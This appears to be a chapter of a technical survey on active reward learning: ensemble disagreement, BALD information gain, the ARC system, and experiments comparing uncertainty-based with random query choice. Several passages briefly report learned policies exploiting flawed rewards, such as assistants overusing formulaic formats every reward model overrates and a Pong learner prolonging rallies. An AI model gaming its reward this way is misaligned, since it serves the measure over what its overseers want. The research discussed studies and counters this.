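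A reward model's predictions could change if the teacher had rated other clips or if training had started from another random point. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) shows that an ordinary ensemble captures only the second source of variation, though this was the larger source in the paper's classification experiments. The proofs assume that some setting of the model's parameters is correct, which is a strong assumption for a reward model.

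Reward models do tend to disagree more about behaviour that is unlike the rated behaviour. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each of three language tasks, two of which used human comparisons. They started with five language models that differed only in the random seed used for *pretraining*, the long first stage of training on general text, and trained each one five times on the task. On familiar data, the 25 reward models' accuracies were typically within a percentage point of each other. After a language model had been trained to score well on one of them and its answers had drifted, the reward models agreed much less about which answers were better.

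But that disagreement depended on how the models were pretrained. Reward models that shared a pretraining seed tended to overrate the same answers, and even an ensemble with five different seeds had errors that all its members shared. Assistants trained against such ensembles overused formulaic answer formats, which every reward model rated highly. A learner that looks for disagreement will never ask the teacher about errors that all the models share.

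Adding models to an ensemble doesn't fix the problem of shared errors. If each model's error has variance $s^2$ and the errors of any two models have correlation $\rho$, the expected disagreement in a large ensemble is about $s^2(1-\rho)$. When $\rho$ is 0.9, the disagreement reflects only a tenth of the models' error variance, and a hundred more models would only measure that tenth more precisely. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) therefore recommends measuring how far the errors overlap on the behaviour the policy actually produces, instead of relying on the number of models or their different origins. This requires trusted ratings of that behaviour.

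Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, measured how well disagreement between the members of an ensemble tracks error. They trained one reward model on a large set of human comparisons between summaries and used it as the teacher, so they knew the right probability for every answer. They then trained ensembles on a sample of its answers. The rank correlation between disagreement and actual error was about 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. Choosing queries by disagreement did no better than choosing at random, which they attribute largely to these poor estimates of uncertainty. They suspect the estimates were poor because all the members began as copies of a single pretrained language model.

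That arrangement is still used because it takes little compute. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a system for choosing which language-model answers to compare, keeps one pretrained model frozen and trains only small networks on top of it. Each small network takes the same list of numbers describing an answer and returns a score, and the standard deviation of the scores is the uncertainty estimate. If the frozen model gives a good answer and a bad one nearly the same description, none of the small networks can distinguish them, and this failure won't raise the standard deviation.

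Models can also make the same mistake, and so hardly disagree, when they are all misspecified in the same way. For example, ten straight-line models that predict ratings from tree cover, all fitted to plenty of ratings of lightly planted streets, would make the same mistake about dense woodland.

Ratings have one advantage over comparisons here, because comparisons determine only differences in reward. Two reward models can agree about every comparison and still give the same answer different scores. Eisenstein and colleagues had to add a training penalty that pulls the scores of each compared pair towards zero, and they note that models trained on separate judgements of individual answers don't need it.

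### Uncertainty that more ratings would remove

A learner may be unsure of a rating because it doesn't know what the teacher wants. This is *epistemic uncertainty*, which more ratings would remove. Even a learner that knew the teacher's goal perfectly would face *aleatoric uncertainty*, because she might rate the same clip differently if she is distracted or the clip is a borderline case.

The boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on what the learner records. If the teacher marks a vacuum cleaner down for noise only while the baby is asleep, and the cleaner can't sense whether the baby is asleep, her ratings will look random however many it collects. Jain and Bates make the general point that reducing aleatoric uncertainty takes richer data, not just more of the same kind.

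To separate the two kinds, we need a measure of uncertainty about an answer. For a good-or-bad rating where "good" has probability $p$, the *entropy* in bits is

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

It is 1 when $p = 0.5$ and 0 when the answer is certain. Now imagine ten reward models, each of which predicts a probability of "good". Averaging the ten probabilities and taking the entropy of the result gives the total uncertainty. Taking the entropy of each model separately and then averaging gives the part that would remain if we knew which model was right. The difference is what the answer is expected to reveal about the models:

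$$\underbrace{I(y; r \mid q, D)}_{\text{epistemic}} = \underbrace{H[\,y \mid q, D\,]}_{\text{total}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{r}\, H[\,y \mid q, r\,]}_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

This is the *expected information gain*. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues proposed it in this form in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011), under the name BALD, for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement. According to *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022), statisticians who design experiments had already used the quantity since the 1950s, and one version of "query by committee" also computes it.

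| Probability of "good" in ten models | Spread (standard deviation) | Total | Aleatoric | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Five at 0.05, five at 0.95 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Five at 0.4, five at 0.6 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Five at 0, five at 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.11 |

The first two rows have the same average, 0.5, so a learner that uses only the average can't distinguish them. In the first row, every model gives "good" and "bad" equal probability, so a rating wouldn't help show which models are right. In the second, five models give "good" a probability near 1 and five give it a probability near 0, so one rating will be strong evidence against half of them.

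A learner that asks wherever total uncertainty is highest is as likely to choose the first query as the second, and it will tend to repeat the first even after the teacher has answered it. Houlsby and colleagues point to demonstrations of this failure, in which such a rule keeps returning to the noisiest cases. The rule is harmless when the noise is the same everywhere, as the Gaussian-process example assumes. The most uncertain outcome is then also the most informative. The expected gain in that example is $\tfrac12\log_2(1 + v/\sigma_n^2)$, which is 0.47 bits at outcome 0 and 1.73 bits at outcome 3. If the teacher's ratings of outcome 3 were much noisier, with a noise variance of 2, the gain there would fall to 0.29 bits and outcome 0 would be the better query.

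The last two rows of the table show that disagreement and information gain can also differ. The models are equally spread out in both rows, but the gain is almost four times as large in the last one. Half the models in that row give "good" a probability of zero, so a single "good" rating would eliminate them. Jain and Bates prove that with plenty of data the gain is approximately the variance of the probabilities divided by $2p(1-p)$ (in natural units, not bits), so the same spread gives a larger gain when the answer is nearly certain.

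Disagreement is even less reliable if you measure it from the models' votes instead of their probabilities. If five models give a probability of 0.49 and five give 0.51, the votes split evenly, which is the greatest disagreement possible, but the teacher's answer would provide only about 0.0003 bits of information. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) describes the most common measure of disagreement in research on comparisons as the variance of the predicted label. Gleave and Irving used the variance of the probabilities, which avoids this particular mistake.

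### Two ways to compute the same gain

In the earlier example, the vacuum cleaner assigned equal probability to an owner who wants the dust gone and an owner who wants quiet, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The owner who wants the dust gone would call a noisy pass through the kitchen "good" with probability 0.9, and the owner who wants quiet would do so with probability 0.3.

The learner can value this query by working through the possible answers. "Good" has probability 0.6 and would raise the probability of the dust goal to 0.75, leaving 0.81 bits of uncertainty. "Bad" has probability 0.4 and would lower it to 0.125, leaving 0.54 bits. The expected remaining uncertainty is $0.6 \times 0.81 + 0.4 \times 0.54 = 0.70$ bits, so the query would reduce uncertainty by 0.30 bits on average.

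The BALD formula gives the same result without updating any beliefs. The average probability of "good" is 0.6, which has an entropy of 0.97 bits. The entropies under each goal are 0.47 and 0.88 bits, which average 0.68. The difference is again 0.30 bits. Returning to the dock scores zero because either owner would call it good with probability 0.8.

The second route takes much less computation because it uses only the learner's current beliefs. With 1,000 clips and five possible ratings, the first would need 5,000 trial updates of those beliefs before every query. In both routes the learner plans only one query ahead, but Houlsby and colleagues cite proofs that choosing queries one at a time can come close to the best set.

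For ratings on a continuous scale, the total variance can be split similarly into the average noise variance and the variance of the models' mean predictions. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) points out that this method can miss disagreement that doesn't affect the mean. Suppose one model predicts that the teacher won't care about a clip and will rate it 0, while another predicts that she will either love it or hate it, rating it +1 or −1 with equal probability. Both means are 0, so the variance method finds no epistemic uncertainty, but the information gain is one bit because any rating would show which model was right.

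### How far to trust the split

These calculations are exact if the learner's set of models represents its real uncertainty. An ensemble of five neural networks represents it only roughly, so the estimates are less accurate.

Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, found that some of the trouble comes from the arithmetic of small ensembles. If four of five models are certain of "good" and the fifth gives it a probability of 0.9, the formula labels 0.09 bits of uncertainty as aleatoric and only 0.05 as epistemic, even though the only source of uncertainty is one model's slight doubt. The aleatoric part is always larger when confident models differ only slightly. Large networks tend to be confident, and in the paper's image-classification tests the epistemic share of the uncertainty fell to about 20% in the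 largest networks. Adding models to the ensemble raised that share again, but required training them.

Other work finds that epistemic and aleatoric estimates often rise and fall together. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.985 between them for a pretrained image model, compared with 0.312 for one trained from scratch. Reward models for language usually start from pretrained models. *Position* (2025), a critique of uncertainty estimates for language-model agents, cites tests in which supposedly epistemic estimates predicted noise among human annotators just as well as aleatoric ones did. A learner with such an estimate would use its limited queries on cases where people disagree, which separating the two kinds of uncertainty was meant to prevent.

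Information gain is also disputed as a definition of uncertainty. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites a proof that it isn't always highest under complete ignorance, and uses the variance of the predicted probabilities instead. This objection matters less for choosing queries, where the aim is to estimate how much an answer would teach the learner. Information gain measures that directly, provided the underlying models are reasonably good.

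One remedy is to draw more and better samples of the reward models that fit the ratings. Zhou and Biyik keep a belief over 200 combinations of a network's weights and update it after each answer, so they can draw 100 reward models without training 100 networks. Learning from 60 comparisons took about 12 minutes, roughly a fifth of the time an ensemble of five networks needed, and the predicted probabilities were better calibrated than the ensemble's on one of two measures. Most of the answers came from a program rather than a person, and the method has not been tested on reward models as large as those used for language models.

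### Asking about whole stretches of behaviour

Cui and Niekum (2018), in *Active Reward Learning from Critiques*, used these ideas to build ARC, a complete system for robots. The robot proposes a path, and the teacher cuts it into segments and marks each one good or bad. They reasoned that a person can judge an action more easily when she sees what comes before and after it, and that a few cuts let her label many actions at once.

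ARC assumes that "good" means the action is the best one available in that state, given everything that follows, and "bad" means it isn't. If the teacher's goal is $r$, and $Q_r(s,a)$ is the long-run value of action $a$ under the best policy for that goal, the probability that she calls the action good is

$$P(\text{good} \mid s,a,r) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q_r(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\alpha Q_r(s,a')}},$$

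and "bad" has the remaining probability. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how reliable she is. For the cleaner in the hallway, with 13 for going left and 10 for going right, $\alpha = 0.5$ gives "good" a probability of 0.82 for going left. Because this teacher compares each action with the alternatives, a "bad" for turning right also tells the cleaner something about going left. The formula is awkward when there are ties, because two equally good actions get at most 0.5 each, although the teacher should call both good.

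**Sampling candidate goals.** ARC cannot list every possible reward function, so it samples them with a random walk called Markov chain Monte Carlo. The walk starts from random rewards. It then repeatedly changes them slightly, works out the best policy for the new rewards, and checks how well they explain the labels so far. It always accepts new rewards that are at least as probable as the old ones, and if they are only a third as probable, it accepts them a third of the time. Most of the rewards it visits therefore fit the labels well, and ARC keeps every twentieth sample.

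ARC predicts how the teacher would label any action in any state by averaging the probability of "good" over the sampled goals. If an action is best under nearly all of those goals, the teacher will almost certainly call it good.

**Weighing the change in belief.** ARC then pretends to receive each label in turn, samples a new set of goals, and measures how far its belief $B$ has moved. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P(i)\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$, which is zero when two distributions are the same. Cui and Niekum cite Kulick, Lieck and Toussaint (2014), in *The Advantage of Cross Entropy over Entropy in Iterative Information Gathering*, for evidence that it helps a learner avoid getting stuck. The score weights each change by the probability of the label that would cause it:

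$$G(s,a) = P(\text{good})\,D(B_{\text{good}}\,\|\,B) + P(\text{bad})\,D(B_{\text{bad}}\,\|\,B).$$

The weights are essential because they account for how likely each answer is. If ARC is 99% sure that an action is good, hearing "bad" would overturn its beliefs, but this will rarely happen. With exact probabilities, this score equals the expected information gain. For the noisy pass through the kitchen, it is $0.6 \times 0.19 + 0.4 \times 0.46 = 0.30$ bits, as before.

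To find paths for the teacher to rate, ARC takes some of its sampled goals and generates the best path for each. Every candidate is therefore a sensible attempt at something the teacher might want, and none has to come from the robot's current policy. Considering every path would be impractical, because four possible actions give 65,536 action sequences of length eight from a single starting point, too many to score. Picking the most informative action at each step would be quick, but the robot might move back and forth between two states, which a person would struggle to judge.

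To score a path, ARC goes through it action by action. It gives each action the label it expects and adds that to its data before scoring the next, so a path gets little credit for asking the same thing twice. Later scores rest on more guesses, so ARC discounts them:

$$G(\text{path}) = \sum_i \beta^i\, G(s_i,a_i), \qquad \beta = 0.9.$$

By the eighth action the weight is below a half. The path with the highest total goes to the teacher.

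### What the tests of ARC found

In a small demonstration on a 5×5 grid, ARC asked about single actions and tended to choose places with features it hadn't seen. Its policy loss, which measures how far its policy falls short of the best one, dropped from 60% to zero after four labels. Its estimated information gains ranged from 4.3 to 5.3, but a good-or-bad label can't carry more than one bit. Approximation must have inflated the estimates, so they are useful at most for ranking queries.

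In the main tests, the teacher was a program that knew the true rewards and labelled every action correctly. One task was to navigate 8×8 grids whose squares had between 8 and 48 features with random values. There were 100 grids for each number of features. In the other task, a simulated robot arm learned where to place an object relative to two objects already on a table. This task had four true goals, with 100 runs for each.

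Cui and Niekum compared ARC with a method that proposed paths at random and with active sampling, an earlier method by Lopes and colleagues. Active sampling picked the states where the robot was least sure what to do and asked the teacher to demonstrate the right action in each. A demonstration usually gives more information than a label, because most actions in any state are wrong and a "bad" label rules out only one of them.

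On the grids, ARC did much better than random paths for the same number of rounds. Active sampling was ahead of ARC after four rounds, but after twelve the two were close, and ARC was slightly better on the grids with fewer features. In the object-placing task, ARC did better than both alternatives after about five rounds. One of that task's four goals had several equally good actions in some states, and active sampling couldn't find them all.

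The comparison per label was more favourable to ARC. For paths of eight actions on the 48-feature grids, it reached a lower policy loss than either alternative with the same number of labels. But this result depends on how the teacher's work is counted. Cui and Niekum counted a cut, a label and a demonstration as one unit each, and repeats as a tenth of a unit. A path needed only two or three segments on average, while active sampling asked for eight demonstrations per round. The teacher watches and judges all eight actions in a path, but the count includes only the places where her verdict changes. If inspecting each action is most of the work, much of ARC's advantage disappears.

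Wrong labels also made ARC's policy worse when Cui and Niekum tested it with up to 40% noise in the labels. At 40% noise, ARC did better with a lower $\alpha$, which makes the learner trust each label less. No person labelled a path in any of these tests, so the tests don't show whether people find the proposed paths easy to judge, or whether people use "good" to mean the best possible action rather than a reasonable one.

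ARC also needs a lot of computation. It has to sample two new sets of goals for every action on every candidate path, and each sampling step solves a planning problem. Ten candidate paths of eight actions would take 160 sampling runs. On an 8×8 grid, a run needed about 12,000 steps to settle. At that rate, ARC would solve nearly two million planning problems before the teacher sees a path.

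## Does asking where the learner is unsure beat asking at random?

ARC did better than random paths, but the tests used small problems and a program as the teacher. To test whether such gains occur elsewhere, researchers train two learners that draw on the same pool of behaviour and receive the same number of answers. One asks where its reward models' predictions are uncertain, and the other picks its queries at random. Random choice is a strong baseline because it takes no computation and still works when the learner's uncertainty estimates are poor. Nearly all of these tests use comparisons instead of ratings, and in most, a program answers in place of a person.

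### Mixed results since 2017

Christiano and colleagues ran one of the first such tests on large neural networks. Their learner trained three reward models, drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed, and asked about the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. For comparison, they trained it again on random pairs, with five runs of 700 answers each on every simulated robot task and three runs of 5,500 answers each on every Atari game. A program answered every query using the true score. The results varied by task, and on some tasks the learner did worse when it chose pairs by disagreement than when it chose them at random. They called their rule a crude approximation and said they would ideally use the expected value of each answer.

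Two other changes to the same system had clearer effects. When the learner asked all its queries at the start of training, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong without trying to score, so rallies went on indefinitely. Showing single frames instead of clips would have required many more comparisons to get the same results.

A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) went back to choosing clips at random in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They said that the disagreement estimates had not improved on random choice and had slowed updates to the reward model. They give no figures for this, so it adds little to the 2017 result. Starting the learner off with recordings of an expert playing did save human time, typically halving the amount needed for a given score. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game that is hard to explore, learners without the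 recordings made no progress. A better rule for choosing clips would probably not have helped them, because their own play gave the teacher so little to judge.

In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) got a better result for active choice. They built six simulated teachers. One always answered correctly, and each of the others had a single quirk, such as giving the wrong answer a tenth of the time or paying most attention to the end of a clip. A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk from 1,000 or 2,000 comparisons, with ten runs for each setting. Asking where an ensemble disagreed, or where a single model's prediction had the highest entropy, beat random choice. Picking clips that were as different as possible from one another did not beat random choice and took longer to compute.

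This robot had more varied behaviour to ask about than the 2017 learners. It began by practising without feedback, trying to reach as many different states as it could, and it could ask about anything it had done since. That may be why choosing carefully helped, but Lee and colleagues compared selection rules on only this task. They conclude that the effects of these design choices vary with the task.

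The benefit can also depend on how many comparisons the learner starts with. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) reports a test on recorded behaviour from a simulated running robot. With 50 random comparisons to start and 10 more per round, the final score was 41.6 when the learner chose by disagreement and 34.2 when it chose at random. The advantage was smaller with 25 starting comparisons, probably because these were too few to train a useful ensemble. It was also smaller with 100, probably because these were enough to train a good reward model even with random choice. *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, a dissertation that tested explanations for the mixed results of 2017, found that the benefit also depends strongly on the environment and the task.

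Newer methods have not settled the question. *LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning from simulated teachers with conflicting goals, compares random choice with picking the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large. Picking uncertain pairs brought a modest gain, but the amount of behaviour in each query mattered much more. This fits the earlier finding about clips and single frames, though longer clips also take longer to watch. Christiano and colleagues found longer clips more useful per clip but less useful per frame.

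### Sixty queries on twelve robot tasks

Zhou and Biyik tested active choice more broadly, on recorded behaviour from 12 tasks that included running robots, a robot hand twirling a pen, and mazes. The learner started with eight comparisons, then asked for 60 more, one at a time, from a pool of 150,000 pairs. A program answered the comparisons and picked the worse clip roughly 5–15% of the time. They ran each task with 12 random seeds and scored each reward model on how well it predicted the answers to 3,000 other comparisons.

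They did this with five ways of representing uncertainty about the reward model, and for each one compared random queries with queries chosen for their expected information gain. The table shows how much choosing by information gain improved the average score over the 60 queries, on a normalised scale. The last column gives the probability of an improvement at least this large if choosing this way made no real difference.

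| How the learner represents its uncertainty | Gain from active choice | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | +0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Bell curve fitted around one trained network (Laplace) | +0.04 | 0.011 |
| Random walk over the network's last layer | +0.03 | below 0.001 |
| Zhou and Biyik's method, a belief over 200 combinations of weights | +0.01 | 0.077 |
| One network with parts switched off at random (dropout) | −0.02 | 0.825 |

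The ensemble gained the most from choosing its queries. But even with actively chosen queries, it scored 0.05 below Zhou and Biyik's method, which lost only 0.01 when its queries were random. Someone using an ensemble with random queries would therefore gain more by switching to Zhou and Biyik's method and keeping the queries random (about 0.16) than by keeping the ensemble and choosing the queries actively (0.12).

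The acquisition function also mattered. When the learner chose queries by disagreement or total entropy instead of information gain, neither Zhou and Biyik's method nor the random walk did better than with random queries. With disagreement, Zhou and Biyik's method did especially badly on two of the twelve tasks, which pulled down its average.

They also tested the five methods on comparisons that crowd workers had already made. None learned to predict the workers' answers well, and none did better with active choice than with random choice. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the workers wanted different things, while their method assumes a single teacher with a single goal. That is plausible, but they ran no matching test with one person's answers, so ordinary mistakes could be the cause. The gains in the table came from a program that answered according to one fixed goal, with errors of exactly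 the kind the reward model assumes.

### A tenfold saving with a language model

The largest measured saving comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026). Asghari, Chute and colleagues trained Gemma, a Google language model with nine billion parameters, on up to 200,000 prompts about writing, coding, mathematics and many other topics. The teacher was again a program, a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scored two answers to a prompt, used the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the scores into a probability of choosing each answer, and picked one at random according to those probabilities.

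The learner works through the prompts in batches of 64:

1. For each prompt, the current language model writes 16 answers, which make 120 possible pairs.
2. A hundred reward heads, small networks attached to the same language model, each predict the probability that one answer in a pair would beat the other.
3. The learner sends the simulated rater the pair whose predicted probability varies most across the hundred heads.
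4. After 64 choices, it updates the reward model, the heads and the language model, and moves on to the next batch.

Each head adds the output of a small, fixed random network to the output of a network that learns from the choices. The fixed network helps keep the heads' predictions different where the data provide little information. Together, the hundred heads add less than 5% to the model's size. Like the small networks in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, they all share one description of each answer, so none of them can use information that it leaves out.

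One prompt is to classify a comment about the water in vegetables as positive or negative. The heads agreed most on the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a human's choice between those teaches the learner almost nothing. Their predictions varied most on the pair "positive" and "Neutral." A learner that picks two of the 16 answers at random will often waste its query on a pair like the first.

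To measure performance, Asghari and colleagues had the same simulated rater compare the trained model's answers with the original model's on 1,000 new prompts. With fewer than 20,000 choices, their learner matched a conventional one that had used 200,000.

That tenfold saving comes partly from choosing queries and partly from updating the models continually. The conventional learner works *offline*. It collects every choice using answers from the original language model, then fits a reward model, then trains the language model. Asghari and colleagues also built an online learner that updates both models after every batch. Like the active learner, it writes 16 answers per prompt, but it picks two of them at random to ask about. Comparing it with the offline learner therefore shows how much continual updating helps, and comparing it with the active learner shows how much choosing the pair helps.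 The active learner also has a larger reward network, but giving the others a larger one didn't help them. Asghari and colleagues describe both gains as enormous.

Continual updating also worked well only after a change to the training signal. In the basic method, the signal is $p - \tfrac12$, where $p$ is the predicted probability that an answer beats its rival. The answer becomes more likely if the signal is positive and less likely if it is negative. Earlier online learners of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small constant $\epsilon$ to the signal.

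They also project a thousandfold saving after a million choices, which is an extrapolation. They fitted the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

to the win rates of the active and the offline learner, where $n$ is the number of choices and $b$ sets how quickly the remaining losses shrink. On these curves, the offline learner would need a billion choices to match the active learner's million. That is 5,000 times as many as it had in the experiment.

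The projection is also very sensitive to $b$. If both curves hold, the saving grows in proportion to $n$ raised to the power $b_{\text{active}}/b_{\text{offline}} - 1$. For the saving to rise from tenfold at 20,000 choices to a thousandfold at a million, $b_{\text{active}}/b_{\text{offline}}$ must be about 2.2. If that ratio were 1.5, the saving at a million choices would be about seventyfold.

A program, not a person, chose between answers throughout this experiment, and the same program judged the language model trained on its choices. The experiment shows that the learner can pick up that program's preferences quickly. People are less consistent, so the saving could be smaller with human teachers.

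### What the best possible rule could guarantee

If a selection rule fails to beat random choice, the rule might be poor, or there might be little to gain from any rule. Theory can help tell which by finding the fewest queries any rule would need. Zhao and Jun (2026) do this for a fixed pool of answer pairs in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. They describe each pair by a list of numbers $z$, and the teacher prefers the first answer with probability $\psi(z^\top\theta^*)$, where $\theta^*$ holds the true weights and $\psi(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. The sign of $z^\top\theta^*$ shows which answer is better, and its size is the pair's *margin*. The label complexity is the number of queries the learner needs to get the sign right for every pair in the pool, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

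Suppose the learner gives each pair $z$ a share $\lambda_z$ of its queries. What those queries reveal about the weights depends on the information matrix

$$H(\lambda) = \sum_{z} \lambda_z\, \psi'(z^\top\theta^*)\, z z^\top,$$

and the difficulty of the whole problem is

$$\rho^* = \min_{\lambda}\, \max_{z}\, \frac{z^\top H(\lambda)^{-1} z}{(z^\top\theta^*)^2}.$$

The numerator measures how uncertain the pair's score remains, and the denominator is the squared margin. A pair is therefore hard to settle if its score is uncertain or its two answers are nearly tied. The best shares make the hardest pair as easy to settle as possible. Zhao and Jun give an algorithm that works in rounds and stops concentrating on pairs once it has settled them. The main term in its label complexity is $\rho^*$ times logarithmic factors, with further terms for getting started.

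They also prove that, ignoring logarithmic factors, no method that is reliable for every possible set of weights can improve on $\rho^*$ by more than a constant factor. That factor is $1/(8\psi(B)(1-\psi(B)))$, where $B$ is the largest margin in the pool. It is about 1.2 when $B$ is 2 and about 19 when $B$ is 5, so the guarantee is tight only if no preference is very strong.

The algorithm is cumbersome, so they also propose a simpler rule. It queries the pair with the largest value of

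$$D(z) - |z^\top\hat\theta|,$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the current estimate of the weights and $D(z)$ is the margin of error for the pair's score. If a pair scores 3, give or take 2, the first answer is almost certainly better and the rule gives −1. If another pair scores 0.2, give or take 0.5, either answer could be better and the rule gives 0.3. A learner that simply asked where its margin of error was widest would pick the first pair, even though it already knows the answer.

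The saving can be large. Suppose there are $d$ unrelated pairs, one with a small margin $\varepsilon$ and the rest with a margin of 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a rule based only on the margin of error needs about $d/\varepsilon^2$ queries, because it spreads them almost evenly, while the simpler rule needs about $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and a smallest margin of 0.1, that is 10,000 queries compared with 200.

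These guarantees assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the learner already has, which rules out a misspecified model. The pool must also contain no exact ties, because if two answers were equally good, the learner would keep asking without ever settling which was better.

A more practical objection to the aim itself is that, in the example, the learner uses about as many queries on the closest pair as on the other 99 together, although a mistake on that pair harms the teacher a tenth as much as a mistake on any other. Zhao and Jun leave open how the accuracy of a reward model affects the policy trained on it.

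They did test the simpler rule on recorded human answers, using a public collection of comparisons between AI assistants' replies. A linear reward model on top of a frozen language model learned from batches of 50 queries. Over 50 runs, it predicted held-out comparisons better with this rule than with random choice or four other selection rules. It was also better at picking the best of eight new answers, according to two other reward models, though some of the differences were within the margin of error. So active choice can help with human answers, at least when most of the model is fixed.

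### Why the gains are often small

Gleave and Irving blamed poor uncertainty estimates when actively choosing queries didn't help, and the results for dropout suggest the same cause. But better estimates don't guarantee a bigger gain. In a check on one task, Zhou and Biyik's method had the lowest calibration error of the five, yet it gained almost nothing from choosing its queries. Perhaps choosing queries helps less when the learner already gets more out of every answer.

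A learner that picks many queries at once may pick near-copies of the same one. In the earlier example, a rating of the vacuum cleaner's noisy pass through the kitchen was worth 0.30 bits. Two such ratings are worth 0.49 bits, not 0.59, because the second partly repeats the first. If the learner added up the separate values of ten copies, they would total almost 3 bits, although it has only 1 bit of uncertainty to remove. Lee and colleagues' robot asked 100 or 200 queries at a time, so near-copies could have limited its results. However, it did no better when they had it choose uncertain queries that differed from one another, perhaps because their measure of difference between clips was crude. Zhou and Biyik's learner asked one query at a time, so repeats within a batch can't explain its small gains.

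A learner that asks one query at a time can still keep asking the same kind of question. Zhao and Jun made an artificial pool of 100 pairs in which the 40 hardest were all closely related. A rule that always asked about the pair with the smallest predicted margin concentrated on those 40, left the learner unsure about many of the easy pairs, and did much worse than random choice.

Noise can also cancel the benefit, because the queries a learner finds hardest to predict are often hard for the teacher too. One of the simulated teachers in *B-Pref* declares a tie when two clips are about equally good. It declared more ties when the robot chose by uncertainty, but the robot still learned to walk better than with random queries. A tired person might guess instead of reporting a tie. Lee and colleagues found that learners choosing by disagreement often did badly when a tenth of the answers were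 wrong, but this doesn't show whether random queries would have done better. Learners seem to learn less from human answers than from a program's. In the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues found that human answers often worked only about as well as 40% fewer answers from a program.

Finally, a learner can get better at predicting answers that don't affect what it does, for example because they concern behaviour its policy has already abandoned. When Zhou and Biyik trained policies on their reward models, the policies all performed about equally well, despite the clear differences in prediction. They did about as well as policies trained on the true reward, or slightly worse. This may be partly due to the recorded behaviour used in training, since a learner trained on good examples can do well by copying them and largely ignoring the reward.

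## Which ratings would change what the learner does?

Zhou and Biyik's results suggest that better predictions don't guarantee a better policy. A learner can instead look for ratings that would change what it does.

Suppose the delivery robot moves to a new district with three routes to a customer's door. Its reward model gives each route an estimated rating and a standard deviation. Assume its uncertainty is normally distributed and one query would reveal a route's true rating exactly.

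| Route | Estimated rating | Standard deviation | Chance of beating 0.8 | Expected gain per trip from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 0.8 | 0.05 | – | 0.0004 |
| Towpath | 0.7 | 0.2 | 31% | 0.04 |
| Railway cutting | −1 | 0.5 | 0.02% | 0.00002 |

A learner that asks where it is most uncertain will ask about the railway cutting, as will one that maximises expected information gain. If the teacher's ratings had noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a rating of the cutting would provide 2.35 bits and a rating of the towpath only 1.16. But to beat the main road, the cutting would have to be 3.6 standard deviations better than its estimate, and the towpath only half a standard deviation better, so the robot will almost certainly avoid the cutting whatever the teacher says.

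The last column shows what decision theorists call the value of information. If the towpath's true rating is 0.95, the robot switches to it and gains 0.15 on every trip, but if the rating is below 0.8, the robot stays on the main road and gains nothing. Averaged over the possible ratings, asking about the towpath is worth about 2,000 times as much as asking about the cutting.

### Accuracy where it matters

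Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva apply a similar idea to whole policies. In *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026), their learner has a fixed set of recorded behaviour and can get ratings for a small part of it. Its reward model is deliberately cautious and subtracts a multiple of its own uncertainty from every prediction. They prove that the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most a fixed amount, which depends on the recordings and which no rating can change, plus

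$$\frac{2\alpha}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi^*}}\big[\sigma(s,a)^2\big]}.$$

Here $\sigma(s,a)$ is the reward model's uncertainty, $\alpha$ sets how cautious the model is, and $d^{\pi^*}$ is the visitation distribution of the best policy. Uncertainty about places the best policy never visits doesn't enter the formula. Unlike the guarantee from Jia and colleagues, this one doesn't need ratings that cover every policy the learner might adopt, because a cautious model is very unlikely to overrate anything. The proof assumes rewards and movements are linear in known features. The places the best policy visits are also unknown during learning, so any practical rule has to rely on a guess about them.

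Where accuracy is measured matters for language models too. Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it ranks pairs of answers correctly on a standard benchmark. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that training applies the reward model only to the current policy's answers to the training prompts, which may differ a lot from those in the benchmark. In experiments in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), reward models that were more accurate on the RewardBench2 benchmark tended to produce worse language models.

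A badly wrong reward may also need only a few corrections. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start with a hand-written reward and train a policy on it. They then collect comparisons between that policy's behaviour and a reference policy's. Where the comparisons contradict the reward, their method mostly lowers the reward for the behaviour the teacher disliked and tries to leave the rest unchanged. They tested it on a set of tasks where learners exploit flawed rewards, with a program supplying the comparisons. It matched or beat methods that learned a reward from scratch, and it needed substantially fewer comparisons.

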